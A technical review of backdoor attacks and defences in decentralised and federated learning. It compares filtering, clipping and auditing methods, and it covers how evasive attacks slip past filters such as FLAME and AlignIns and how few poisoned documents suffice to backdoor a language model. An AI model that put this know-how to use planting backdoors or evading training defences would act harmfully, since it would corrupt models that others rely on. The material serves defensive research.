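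The backdoor peaked highest on the ring, but with several weak defences the ring also recovered fastest. After the attack, the backdoor's success rate there took 16 rounds to fall below 50% with SPP and 22 rounds with DeepSight. On the networks with many shortcuts, neither defence suppressed the backdoor before training ended. The ring probably recovers faster because the backdoor reaches fewer nodes, so fewer infected neighbours keep passing it back. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring survives only near its source, which supports this explanation.

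Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor on all six networks, and both did so within six rounds. Trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, suppressed it immediately on five. On the sixth, a small-world network in which most links are local and a few are long, the backdoor persisted and final attack success was 43.9%.

### Strict filtering can cost accuracy and still fail

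In UBAR, a node first keeps the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then accepts only those whose models make smaller errors than its own on its local data. An honest neighbour with different data may fail the second test, whereas a backdoored model can pass easily because it works normally on clean inputs.

The results fit this weakness. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, under the A3FL attack, the worst node's clean accuracy was 72.4% with UBAR and 79.2% with trimmed mean. Attack success was 81.9% with UBAR, the highest of all thirteen defences, and 41.7% with trimmed mean.

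On GTSRB with uneven data, UBAR's strictness did provide some protection. Attack success ranged from 7% to 40% across the three attacks, but the worst node's clean accuracy was only 80% to 83%, compared with at least 86% for every other defence.

DeepSight's filtering also reduced accuracy without giving much protection. On CIFAR-10 with even data, it had the lowest clean accuracy under all three attacks, at 81%, while other defences reached 85%. Its attack success averaged 45% over all settings, which ranked in the middle of the defences tested. ABALANCE and FLAME had lower attack success on average and usually lost less accuracy.

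### Outcomes without rejection rates

Bouchiha and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include rejection rates, so it can compare rules but can't show how many malicious updates nodes must reject to stop a backdoor. The 46% attack success rate against BALANCE could occur if a node rejected most malicious updates too late or if it rejected hardly any.

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) did measure acceptance in a test based on BALANCE. The attack is meant to increase errors in general, so it isn't a backdoor. Attackers made up 30% of the fifty nodes and sent models at a chosen distance from the receiving node's own. BALANCE accepts every model within a threshold distance and rejects the rest. The mean error rate over honest nodes was 90% when malicious models were at 95% of the threshold distance, and 29% when they were at 105%.

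A cheaper version of the filter compares compressed summaries of the models, which makes mistakes near the threshold. The random numbers behind the summaries change every round, so the malicious models that get through change as well. This produces rejection rates between zero and 100%:

| Distance relative to threshold | Malicious models rejected | Mean error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 91% |
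| 95% | 26% | 85% |
| 105% | 82% | 68% |
| 120% | 100% | 29% |

Rejecting 82% of the malicious models removed only about 37% of the error that the attack had added. The distances differ slightly between rows, and the 68% has a standard deviation of 9 points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejection rate. Rangwala and colleagues also used a much looser threshold than the original BALANCE (γ = 2 instead of 0.3), which lets accepted models do more damage.

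## Clipping updates instead of rejecting them

With clipping, a node accepts every update but shrinks the large ones, so it never has to identify the attacker. This avoids the all-or-nothing decision that makes a filter fragile near its threshold. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Yar, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2023), an early study of how backdoors spread between nodes, proposed a form of clipping for decentralised learning. A journal version followed in December 2024, with Georgios Syros as first author.

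### Three attackers among sixty nodes

Most of the study's networks have sixty nodes, which learn to recognise handwritten characters from evenly distributed data. The attackers put the trigger on half of their training images and multiply their updates by ten. With three attackers (5% of the nodes), mean attack success was 42% after 70 rounds, and clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. The published formula for attack success averages over all nodes. If that includes the attackers, their three models could account for up to 5 of the 42 percentage points.

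The backdoor was still growing at round 70. Attack success reached 83% by round 110 and 100% by round 200.

The 42% figure also depends on the network and on where the attackers are in it. Yar and colleagues compared random positions with central ones, which they chose using PageRank, a score originally designed to rank web pages by their links.

| Network | Mean number of neighbours | Random positions, round 70 | Central positions, round 70 | Central positions, round 110 |
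|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | 5.5 | 42% | 75% | 99% |
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | 12 | 34% | 42% | 83% |
| Scale-free (Barabási–Albert) | 19.2 | 23% | 41% | 66% |

The backdoor spread more slowly in denser networks, possibly because each neighbour's update has less weight in the average there. If a node weights its own update and its neighbours' equally, each neighbour's update makes up about 15% of the average in the first network, 8% in the second and 5% in the third.

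Losing honest neighbours has the opposite effect. When two, four or six of each node's neighbours in the small-world network crashed, attack success at round 70 rose from 34% to 38%, 41% and 50% respectively. Under equal weights, if a node loses six honest neighbours out of twelve, a remaining attacker's update makes up 1/7 of the average instead of 1/13. A defence that wrongly rejects honest updates shifts the weights in the same way. Monitoring clean accuracy would not detect this, because the same failures raised it from 92% to 95% in runs without attackers.

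On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, three centrally placed attackers reached only 16% by round 70.

### One limit or two

To clip an update U to a maximum length C, a node computes:

U_clipped = U / max(1, ‖U‖/C)

Updates no longer than C stay as they are.

Yar and colleagues first used one limit for everything, including the node's own update. They doubled the number of attackers to six and trained for 200 rounds. The defence failed, and the typical lengths they report suggest why:

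| Source of the update | Typical length | With a single limit of 0.25 | With two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest neighbour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The node itself | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attacker | 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

A single limit of 0.25 leaves the attacker's update as long as the node's own and five times as long as an honest neighbour's. For limits of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the paper reports 91%, 83% and 72% as attack success in one place and as clean accuracy in another. They are probably accuracies, because the introduction gives attack success as 49% under the strictest of these limits. When the researchers set the limit close to 0.05, the model didn't converge.

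The solution was to clip neighbours' updates to 0.1 and the node's own to 1. Most nodes had more than ten neighbours, so a node's own update would carry roughly as much weight as all its neighbours' updates together. Attack success fell to 0% and clean accuracy stayed at 96%. Trimmed mean left attack success at 100% against the same attack and lowered accuracy to 83%.

Clipping an update from length 3.7 to 0.1 leaves 2.7% of its pull, which reduces the total pull as much as rejecting 97.3% of malicious updates would. Clipping has less effect on smaller updates. It would halve an update of length 0.2 and leave one of length 0.1 unchanged. The 0% result therefore comes from an attack that relies on oversized updates, which clipping weakens most.

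### How small pulls add up

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move a node in one round, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round. In the earlier four-node example, with averaging weights of 1/4 and no clipping or training, an attacker that keeps sending 8 moves the honest nodes from 0 to about 7.5 in ten rounds.

Suppose each node now clips the difference between a neighbour's model and its own to at most 0.4. The attacker can then move each honest node by only 0.1 per round, whether it sends 8 or 8,000. The honest nodes all move together, so they don't slow one another down, and they reach 1 after ten rounds and 7.6 after 76. If the attacker is sending 8, its model is then within 0.4 of theirs, so they no longer clip it.

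Local training can stop this drift if it works fast enough. At a recovery rate of 5% per round, the honest nodes settle at 1.9 with clipping and 6.6 without it. At 1%, they settle at about 7.7 either way, and clipping only delays when they reach 7.6, from round 15 to about round 145.

*Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) makes the same point about averaging in general. A constant clipping limit adds a constant bias at every step, so the error can grow indefinitely unless the number of steps is restricted.

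### The retest

Biswas and colleagues tested two-norm clipping on their own networks of sixteen nodes, with two attackers and three neighbours per node, and kept the published limits of 0.1 and 1. The last two columns show the difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from the undefended network and from the idealised defence.

| Data | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, clipping | Accuracy against undefended | Accuracy against idealised |
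|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | over 70% | 32.9% | +1.1 | −7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 72.4% | 24.9% | −4.8 | −16.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.25 | 78.0% | 29.3% | −4.3 | −17.4 |
| FEMNIST | 99.8% | 57.7% | −1.4 | −5.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9% | 9.4% | −8.3 | −28.2 |

Clipping weakened the backdoor in all five settings but did not stop it in any of them. In four settings, it also left accuracy lower than with no defence. The backdoor's success rate was lowest on TinyImageNet, at 9.4%, but clean accuracy there was only 20.0%, so the model may have learned the backdoor poorly because it learned little overall.

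The FEMNIST result is hard to reconcile with the original one, since both tasks involve handwritten characters but attack success rose from 0% to 57.7%. Several conditions changed, however. An attacker was one of three neighbours instead of one of about twelve, so it had a larger share of the neighbours' combined influence. The attack that Biswas and colleagues describe also doesn't scale up malicious updates, so clipping probably has less to remove.

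The smaller neighbourhoods may also explain the lost accuracy. Three neighbours limited to 0.1 each can contribute at most 0.3 together, while the node's own update can contribute up to 1. If every update reaches its limit, the node's own makes up 77% of the total length, so the node learns mostly from its own data. With ten neighbours, that share would be 50%. Yar and colleagues had warned that their limits might not suit difficult tasks or uneven data, and on CIFAR-10 the gap to the idealised defence was about twice as large with uneven data.

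When clipping starts also matters. To improve accuracy, the version that Biswas and colleagues tested begins with an agreement phase, during which nodes don't clip. On CIFAR-10 this phase lasted 50 of the 160 rounds. An undefended network with a single attacker passed 50% attack success within 80 rounds, so much of the backdoor may have entered before clipping began. On FEMNIST the researchers removed the agreement phase because it let the backdoor spread and persist, so the 57.7% is the result with clipping active from the start.

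Biswas and colleagues criticise the method for depending heavily on well-chosen limits without giving a rule for setting them. The 2023 version does suggest setting the single limit by simulating training without attackers and measuring the honest updates, then repeating this for every new dataset. This requires a run known to be clean. The retest used one pair of limits for three image collections and three model designs, so it's a fair test of the published settings but may understate what tuned limits could achieve.

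### What clipped gossip guarantees

Two-norm clipping has only experiments behind it. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, proved bounds for a related method, which clips the difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own, as in the four-node example:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [xᵢ(t) + clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ)]

Neighbour j can move node i by at most wᵢⱼτᵢ in a round, where τᵢ is the limit.

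The guarantee depends on two properties of the network. The attacker weight δ is the largest total averaging weight that attackers hold at any honest node. The spectral gap γ measures how well the honest nodes connect once the attackers are gone. It is 0 if they fall into separate groups and 1 if every honest node has a link to every other. If honest models lie a typical distance ρ from their average, then after one round with a suitable limit they lie within:

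(1 − γ + c√δ) ρ

Averaging among honest nodes reduces the distance by a fraction γ, and the attackers can add back a fraction c√δ, where δ is the attacker weight and c is a constant. If c were 1, a network with γ = 0.6 and an attacker weight of 1/16 would reduce the distance to at most 65% of its previous value. Raising the attacker weight to 1/4 would raise this bound to 90%. If γ were then lowered to 0.3, the bound would be 120%, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the distance shrinks.

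For training, He and colleagues prove that the models approach a point where the honest nodes' average loss stops improving, up to an error proportional to δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the honest nodes' data differ. The bound doubles if the attacker weight δ doubles, and quadruples if the spectral gap γ halves. In their averaging experiments, the error grew almost linearly with δ/γ² but could not be predicted from δ or γ alone.

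Gaucher and colleagues point out that the limit used in the proof is impractical because a node would need to know which of its neighbours are honest. Their method, CG+, needs only b, the number of malicious neighbours a node should tolerate. Each node measures how far its neighbours' models are from its own and uses the (b+1)-th largest distance as the limit. If the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 9 and b is 1, the node shrinks the 9 to 3.

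CG+ has a guarantee when the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, another measure of how hard it is to split, exceeds 2(b + 1). Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an improvement on every network whose connectivity is 2b or less, so the condition can't be loosened much. It is demanding enough that the guarantee doesn't cover the default network of Biswas and colleagues even with a single attacker, though clipping may still help there. Removing the attacker leaves three honest nodes with only two honest neighbours each. By a standard inequality, the connectivity is then at most about 2.1, and tolerating one malicious neighbour requires more than 4.

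Where the condition holds, clipping can be safer than dropping the same models. Gaucher and colleagues tested 26 honest nodes, each with six malicious neighbours, on handwritten digits. Nodes that discarded the six most distant models failed to learn under an attack that pushes the two halves of the network apart, while nodes using CG+ learned. The attack is meant to disrupt training in general and plants no backdoor.

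### Why a bounded error can contain a backdoor

These theorems bound how far the honest models move and how poorly they perform on honest data, but a model can have a backdoor without moving far or performing poorly on that data.

In a fully connected network of twenty honest nodes that uses CG+ to tolerate four attackers, the formulas allow the attackers to shift the honest average in one round of averaging by up to 0.71 times the honest models' typical distance from it. If the nodes keep averaging without training, the total shift can reach 2.4 times the original distance. Meanwhile, the honest nodes converge on the same model, which the attackers have shifted.

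Even a small shift may be enough, because its direction matters as much as its length. Suppose a simple classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its 1,024 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker raises the weights of nine corner pixels by 1/3 each, a change of length 1. A trigger that sets those pixels to 1 now adds 3 to the target class's score. If the attacker spread a change of the same length evenly over all the weights, the trigger would add only about 0.28, although a bound on length limits both changes equally.

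If the corner pixels are zero in ordinary images, honest training won't correct the first change, because the altered weights have no effect on the honest loss. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem for training, with the honest loss no longer improving, and still contain the backdoor. Real images and networks are less simple, but on FEMNIST the undefended network carried a nearly perfect backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy.

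### The same attackers in different positions

Attacker weight and connectivity both depend on where the attackers are in the network. An extreme case from He and colleagues has a single attacker and two groups of n honest nodes. Every honest node is linked to all the others in its group, but only one link joins the two groups. The attacker has one link to each group, so with 100 nodes per group it has 2 of the network's 9,903 links.

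Every node holds a 0 or a 1, and the honest nodes must compute the average. The first group holds only zeros. In one scenario, the second group also holds zeros, but the attacker pretends to be connected to a group of ones. In the other, the second group holds ones and the attacker pretends to be connected to a group of zeros. The two scenarios look identical from the first group, which appears to have one link to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones. The correct average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so any method must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

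Ordinary networks show a milder version of this. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, moving the same number of attackers to better positions more than doubled mean attack success, with or without a filter.

A fixed rejection rate doesn't remove the advantage of having more neighbours. If honest nodes reject 75% of malicious updates, an attacker with three honest neighbours gets an average of 0.75 updates through per round. An attacker with twenty gets an average of five through, more than the three the first attacker would get through with no rejection. If recipients give each update the same weight, the better connected attacker has more influence on the network. The positions of its neighbours then affect how far the backdoor spreads.

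Central positions may help attackers partly because the backdoor spreads faster from them. In Yar and colleagues' small-world network, attackers in central positions were ahead of those in random positions at round 70, but by round 150 attack success was at least 94% for all the placement methods tested. Those runs had no defence, and where clipping or partial rejection slows the spread, a difference in position could last much longer.

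## Filtering by a central server: measured leaks and attack success

A central server sees every update from the clients it samples and trains one shared model, so server experiments are only a comparison for peer networks. But they report both how many malicious updates got past a filter and how well the backdoor then worked, a pair of figures that BackDFL lacks.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, measured both leaks and attack success. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, and the server sampled ten clients in each of 200 rounds. The data were split fairly evenly across clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Depending on the attack, one to four of the ten clients in a round were attackers. They measured attack success on the shared model and averaged it over the last 100 rounds.

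### How the filters decide

*FLAME* (2021) describes a filter that measures the angle between every pair of models and looks for one dense group containing more than half of them. The server discards everything outside the group, clips long updates to the median length and adds random noise to the average. The grouping targets the most damaging malicious models, and the defence relies on clipping and noise for the rest.

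Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) introduced AlignIns in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. The server gives each update two scores. The first is how closely the update's direction agrees with that of the current shared model. The second is how many of the 30% of parameters that the update changes most move in the same direction as in most clients' updates. The server rejects an update if either score is more than one standard deviation from the median, and clips the rest.

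FedMAST, the defence proposed by Subramanian and colleagues, calculates 22 statistics for each update, including its length, its direction and how much each layer changes. It compares them with those of the other updates in the round and with a record of earlier ones, and rejects an update if at least two of the three resulting scores are unusual. It also scores each client over time to catch slow drift that no single update reveals. If a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each parameter over the accepted updates instead of the mean.

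In the main runs, FedMAST started with statistics from 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without those statistics, it accepted the attacker's first two updates, and attack success reached about 20%. It rejected the next 98 updates.

### Rejecting four in five and still failing

The attacks use different methods to avoid detection. In the distributed attack, each of four attackers trains on a different six-pixel piece of a trigger, and the test images contain all 24 pixels. In the gradient-aligned attack, attackers bring the direction of each layer's change closer to that of honest changes. The coordinated attack mixes backdoored updates with a decoy, and the critical-layer attack alters only the layers most important to the backdoor.

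| Attack | Attackers among ten clients | Filter | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 4 | AlignIns | 18.9% | 54.0% | 90.2% |
| Distributed | 4 | FLAME | 15.8% | 18.1% | 89.5% |
| Distributed | 4 | FedMAST | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Gradient-aligned | 3 | AlignIns | 53.8% | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| Gradient-aligned | 3 | FLAME | 50.3% | 26.2% | 94.7% |
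| Gradient-aligned | 3 | FedMAST | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| Coordinated | 3 | AlignIns | 28.1% | 51.8% | 99.0% |
| Coordinated | 3 | FLAME | 20.3% | 19.2% | 85.3% |
| Coordinated | 3 | FedMAST | 0.0% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Critical-layer | 1 | Multi-Krum | 57.0% | 50.8% | 100.0% |
| Critical-layer | 1 | FedMAST | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

AlignIns rejected about 81% of the distributed attack's malicious updates and FLAME about 84%, but the backdoor still worked on nine in ten triggered images. Four attackers send 800 updates in 200 rounds, so FLAME let in 126 of them (15.8%), or more than one every two rounds.

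FedMAST let through 7.7% of the gradient-aligned updates, and attack success was 1.6%. That is close to the roughly 1% seen when it rejected every malicious update, which suggests that the backdoor hardly worked.

A higher rejection rate can coincide with higher attack success. Subramanian and colleagues also built an attack designed to evade FedMAST, with one attacker per round. FLAME accepted 40.6% of the attacker's updates, a much larger share than in the distributed attack, but attack success was much lower, at 26.2%. With only one attacker sending updates, FLAME accepted about 0.4 malicious updates per round, compared with about 0.6 in the distributed attack. The number of accepted updates doesn't determine attack success either, because AlignIns accepted a similar share of the same attacker's updates, 42.2%, and attack success was 98.7%.

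These results appear to come from single runs, since the published spreads describe variation between rounds. FedMAST faced three gradient-aligned attackers in three separate experiments, with attack success of 1.2%, 1.6% and 3.1%. Its rejection rate was 92.3% in the main run and 99.7% in another. Differences of a few points between filters therefore mean little, but the gap between 2% and 90% is far larger than this variation.

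AlignIns did much better in its designers' own tests. With 20% of clients as attackers and evenly distributed data, Xu and colleagues measured a 2.1% success rate for the distributed attack, about the same as when they removed every malicious update by hand. Their guarantee requires fewer than a third of the updates to be malicious. The later test exceeded that limit, with four in ten, but the filter also failed against three attackers in ten, which is within the limit.

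### The malicious share of the average

A server averages what is left after filtering, so the mix of updates that remain matters more directly than the rejection rate. Suppose m malicious and h honest updates arrive in a round. The filter has a rejection rate of r and a false rejection rate of q. On average, m(1 − r) malicious and h(1 − q) honest updates remain, and the malicious share of the average is:

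m(1 − r) / [m(1 − r) + h(1 − q)]

For AlignIns and the distributed attack, m is 4, h is 6, r is 0.811 and q is 0.54:

(4 × 0.189) / (4 × 0.189 + 6 × 0.46) = 0.756 / 3.516 ≈ 21%

Malicious updates made up 40% of all updates before filtering, and rejecting 81% of them only about halved that share. If AlignIns had rejected the same malicious updates but no honest ones, the share would have fallen to about 11%.

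As in peer networks, rejecting honest updates gives more weight to each malicious update that gets through. AlignIns kept about 3.5 of the ten updates on average, so a malicious update among them counted for more than a quarter of the result instead of a tenth.

A filter that rejects a fraction r of malicious updates and a fraction q of honest ones multiplies the ratio of malicious to honest updates by (1 − r)/(1 − q). It therefore lowers the ratio only if it rejects a larger fraction of malicious updates than of honest ones. In this example, the factor for AlignIns is 0.41, the same as for a filter that rejects 59% of malicious updates and no honest ones.

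| Attack and filter | Malicious share before filtering | Malicious share after filtering | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, AlignIns | 40% | 21% | 90.2% |
| Distributed, FLAME | 40% | 11% | 89.5% |
| Gradient-aligned, AlignIns | 30% | 40% | 100.0% |
| Gradient-aligned, FLAME | 30% | 23% | 94.7% |
| Gradient-aligned, FedMAST | 30% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Critical-layer, Multi-Krum | 10% | 11% | 100.0% |

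In two of these tests, filtering raised the malicious share of the accepted updates. The gradient-aligned attackers imitated honest update directions so well that AlignIns rejected 65% of honest updates but only 46% of malicious ones. Multi-Krum kept five of the ten updates every round and included the attacker's slightly more often than random selection would have.

The one-standard-deviation limit probably accounts for many of AlignIns's mistakes. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, about 68% of updates would pass each test and 47% would pass both. AlignIns would then reject 53% of honest updates even with no attackers. The measured rates were 54% against the distributed attack and 52% against the coordinated one.

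The published rates include some rejections of honest updates from before the attack began. The calculated shares are also averages, and leaks may come in bursts. If FLAME had accepted all four distributed attackers in one of every six rounds and none in the others, the malicious share would have been about 45% in the rounds when it accepted them.

The contagion calculation may explain why cutting the malicious share from 40% to 11% achieved so little. With one shared model, aw in the formula aw/(aw + f) is the malicious share of the average. If honest training removed 5% of the backdoor per round (an invented figure), the backdoor would settle at 89% for a share of 40%, 81% for 21% and 69% for 11%. It would fall to 17% only when the share reached 1%.

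In a test on language models, a filter again raised the malicious share of the updates it accepted. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten clients fine-tuned a model together, and the reported counts fit four attackers per round. On a task where the trigger makes the model write negative text, FLAME rejected 15.9% of malicious updates and 49.5% of honest ones. By the formula, that raises the malicious share from 40% to about 53%. Attack success averaged 74% over five attacks, compared with 68% without a defence. The difference may be noise, but Chen and colleagues also conclude that discarding honest updates can strengthen a backdoor. Their own filter rejected 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones, which leaves a malicious share of about 3%, and the backdoor never worked in the test.

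Some honest clients also have their updates wrongly rejected more often than others. Across six FedMAST experiments, five groups of client data produced 6.5% of honest updates but a third of the wrongly rejected ones. FedMAST rejected 69% of the updates from these groups. Under the gradient-aligned attack, the shared model's clean accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the final round, whereas over-rejection reduced accuracy far more for nodes in sparse peer networks on CIFAR-10.

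### A median behind the filter

Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of FedMAST and repeated the gradient-aligned attack. These runs are the closest to a direct test of how attack success changes with the rejection rate, because the attack and most of the defence stay the same. The malicious shares come from the formula above.

| Version of FedMAST | Rejection rate | False rejection rate | Malicious share after filtering | Attack success |
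|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drift score | 29.6% | 25.0% | 29% | 24.1% |
| Without the historical record | 67.5% | 18.2% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Complete | 99.7% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

As expected, attack success fell as more malicious updates were rejected, but it was surprisingly low in the first two rows. Without the historical record, FedMAST missed almost a third of malicious updates, yet the backdoor worked on only 5.7% of triggered images. FLAME had let through a smaller share of malicious updates in the distributed attack, yet attack success was nearly 90%.

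The median is the most likely reason. Suppose five honest updates would change a parameter by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two accepted malicious updates would each change it by 10. The malicious share is 2/7, or 29%, as in the first row of the table. The mean is 2.9 and the median is 1. If the attackers sent 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to about 286 and the median would still be 1. However large the accepted malicious updates are, they shift the median by a place or two within the range of honest values.

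In the main run against this attack, the complete defence used the median in 98.3% of the rounds with attackers. Subramanian and colleagues don't report how often the reduced versions used it. The drift score is also one of the signals that make the server treat a round as suspicious, so the version without it may have used the median less often.

There is also evidence that the median doesn't deserve all the credit. In the same study, trimmed mean dropped four of the ten values for each parameter, which is a step towards taking the median. With only one attacker per round, it still left 85.7% attack success against one attack and 94.4% against another. Gradient-aligned attackers also avoid the extreme values that a median handles best. The study did not test the reduced versions with a mean in place of the median, so it doesn't show how much the median contributes.

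Clipping can make a similar difference. Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on uneven CIFAR-10 data with and without its final clipping step. Both versions used the same rules for rejecting updates, but attack success was 1.7% with clipping and 47.0% without it. How a defence treats the updates it accepts can therefore matter as much as how many it rejects.

### Share or number?

A rejection rate also doesn't show how many malicious updates arrive. The clearest example is a comparison of the distributed-attack result with one from Lian and colleagues, who tested FLAME on the same photographs. Both attacks used a 24-pixel trigger in four pieces, poisoned five images in every batch of 64 and trained for six passes over the attackers' data.

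| | Lian and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per round of ten clients | 0.4 on average | 4 |
| Malicious updates accepted by FLAME | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Accepted malicious updates in 200 rounds | about 13 | 126 |
| Attack success | 8.8% | 89.5% |

The rejection rates are almost equal, but attack success differs tenfold. Lian and colleagues had four attackers among 100 clients and sampled them like any other client, while Subramanian and colleagues included all four in every round. The models, the unevenness of the data and the attackers' learning rates also differed, so the number of attackers per round may not explain the whole gap. *BackFed* lists the timing of attackers' participation among the settings that vary most between papers. A rejection rate is little help in estimating the number of leaks unless the paper also reports that timing.

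The number of malicious updates accepted isn't enough to predict attack success if a defence gives updates different weights. FLTrust compares each update with one trained on trusted clean data and adjusts the length of the submitted update. In the same experiments by Lian and colleagues, FLTrust accepted 58.2% of malicious updates, but attack success was only 6.6%.

Using several attackers seems to help mainly because they send malicious updates more often. Lian and colleagues compared four attackers who each sent one scaled-up update with a single attacker who sent four. After 100 honest rounds, the single attacker's success rate was within 6.1 points of the four attackers' rate. Adding attackers who each took part at the usual rate increased the total number of malicious updates, and it raised attack success in every run that tested this.

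These comparisons can't separate the effect of the number of malicious updates from that of their share, because the server averages about ten updates a round, so the two rise together. Separating them requires holding the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding honest data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models trained in one place.

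They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model write gibberish after the phrase. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one document per billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

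Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the extra dilution. To check this, the researchers trained the 600-million-parameter model on 0.5, 1 and 2 times the normal amount of text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, between about 150 and 250. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on how many poisoned ones an attacker needed.

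For this kind of training, the number of poisoned samples matters far more than their share of the training data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

The figure of 250 documents can't serve as a limit on malicious updates, because an attack on a centrally trained model works differently. That attacker supplies only text, so it can't scale parameters to enlarge its effect, and each document is one of many examples in a single training step. In federated or decentralised learning, a malicious update contains a whole round of poisoned training and is one of perhaps four or ten models averaged together. The attacker in this setting also receives the current model and can adapt to it.

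A training step that contains poison may be a closer equivalent of a malicious update. Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed to see more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that it needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but leave this for further study.

Whether number or share matters more depends on how fast the backdoor fades. Suppose each accepted malicious update moves a shared model a tenth of the remaining way towards the attacker and nothing fades. Seven updates then take it just over halfway, whether they arrive over seven rounds or seven hundred. If rejecting honest updates doubles the weight of each leak to a fifth, four are enough. But if honest training removes 5% of the backdoor per round and the leaks come 100 rounds apart, less than 1% of each one's effect remains when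 the next arrives. The outcome then depends on the number of leaks per round and the weight of each.

The language-model results look like the slow-fading case. Adding clean text widened the gaps between poisoned documents, but the backdoor still formed after about the same number of poisoned documents. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, clean training weakened a finished backdoor. The backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data.

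A backdoor from infrequent poisoning can also last about as long as one from frequent poisoning. In *STAIN-FL*, an infrequent attack under plain averaging peaked at 56.7% success, compared with 77.1% for a continuous one. After the attacks stopped, success was above 25% in an average of 336 rounds for the infrequent attack and 301 for the continuous one. With FedProx, a variant that keeps clients' models closer to the shared one, the averages were 308 rounds for the infrequent attack and 316 for the continuous one. None of these runs included a filter. The model also had only two possible answers, so it may have misclassified some of the triggered videos even without the backdoor.

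## Auditing one training step in ten

Seddik and colleagues study a model owner who inspects only one training step in ten, whereas a server-based filter inspects every update. The owner rejects about 9% of malicious steps, yet attack success in the main test was 7.2%, compared with 99.5% without audits. In the periodic test by Biswas and colleagues, nodes rejected 75% of malicious updates and attack success was still 34%. Seddik and colleagues' scheme relies on penalties to compensate for its low rejection rate, because an owner who catches a trainer cheating gives it less work afterwards. It is unclear whether the published penalty is strong enough to produce the published result.

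### One model, one trainer at a time

The owner lacks the computing power to train the model alone. For each step, the owner picks an outside trainer at random and sends them the current model. The trainer runs the step on a batch of data and returns the result.

With no averaging, a malicious trainer supplies the whole of the next model, and honest trainers can dilute the backdoor only in later steps.

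The owner also knows which batch the trainer was supposed to use, so it can repeat the step and compare the results. A node in decentralised learning can't do this, because its neighbours' data are private.

Repeating a whole training step takes as much computation as the original step. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that takes less. The auditor starts from the same model as the trainer and uses the declared batch, but updates only the last layers. If those layers differ from the trainer's by more than honest repeats usually do, the auditor rejects the step. On small language models, the check was up to three times as fast as a training step.

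This kind of check catches a trainer that secretly swaps the data, but not poison in the data both sides agreed to use. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also excludes such poison from the scope of its audits.

The new experiments simulate an audit that catches a malicious step 90% of the time and never accuses an honest trainer. Seddik and colleagues attribute the 90% figure to PoTS, but the PoTS experiments measured distances between model weights and did not include image classifiers. Detection in those experiments also depended on the model. For one of the four language models, checking the final layer alone revealed poison only when it made up half the batch, though checking a few more layers helped.

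### Planting and removing the backdoor

Seddik and colleagues describe training as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each step is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p. The backdoor counts as active when attack success is at least 50%.

The attacker needs τ malicious steps to activate the backdoor. Once active, the backdoor survives up to π honest steps in a row, so removing it takes π + 1. A single malicious step during that time restores it fully.

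In the attacker's best case, an honest step has no effect on a half-planted backdoor, but in the worst case it erases all progress, so the τ malicious steps must be consecutive. If τ is 3 and the steps are malicious, malicious, honest, malicious, the backdoor is active in the best case, but in the worst case the attacker has completed only one of the three consecutive steps it needs.

The expected number of steps before honest trainers remove an active backdoor is the same in both cases:

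μ_A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p q^(π+1))

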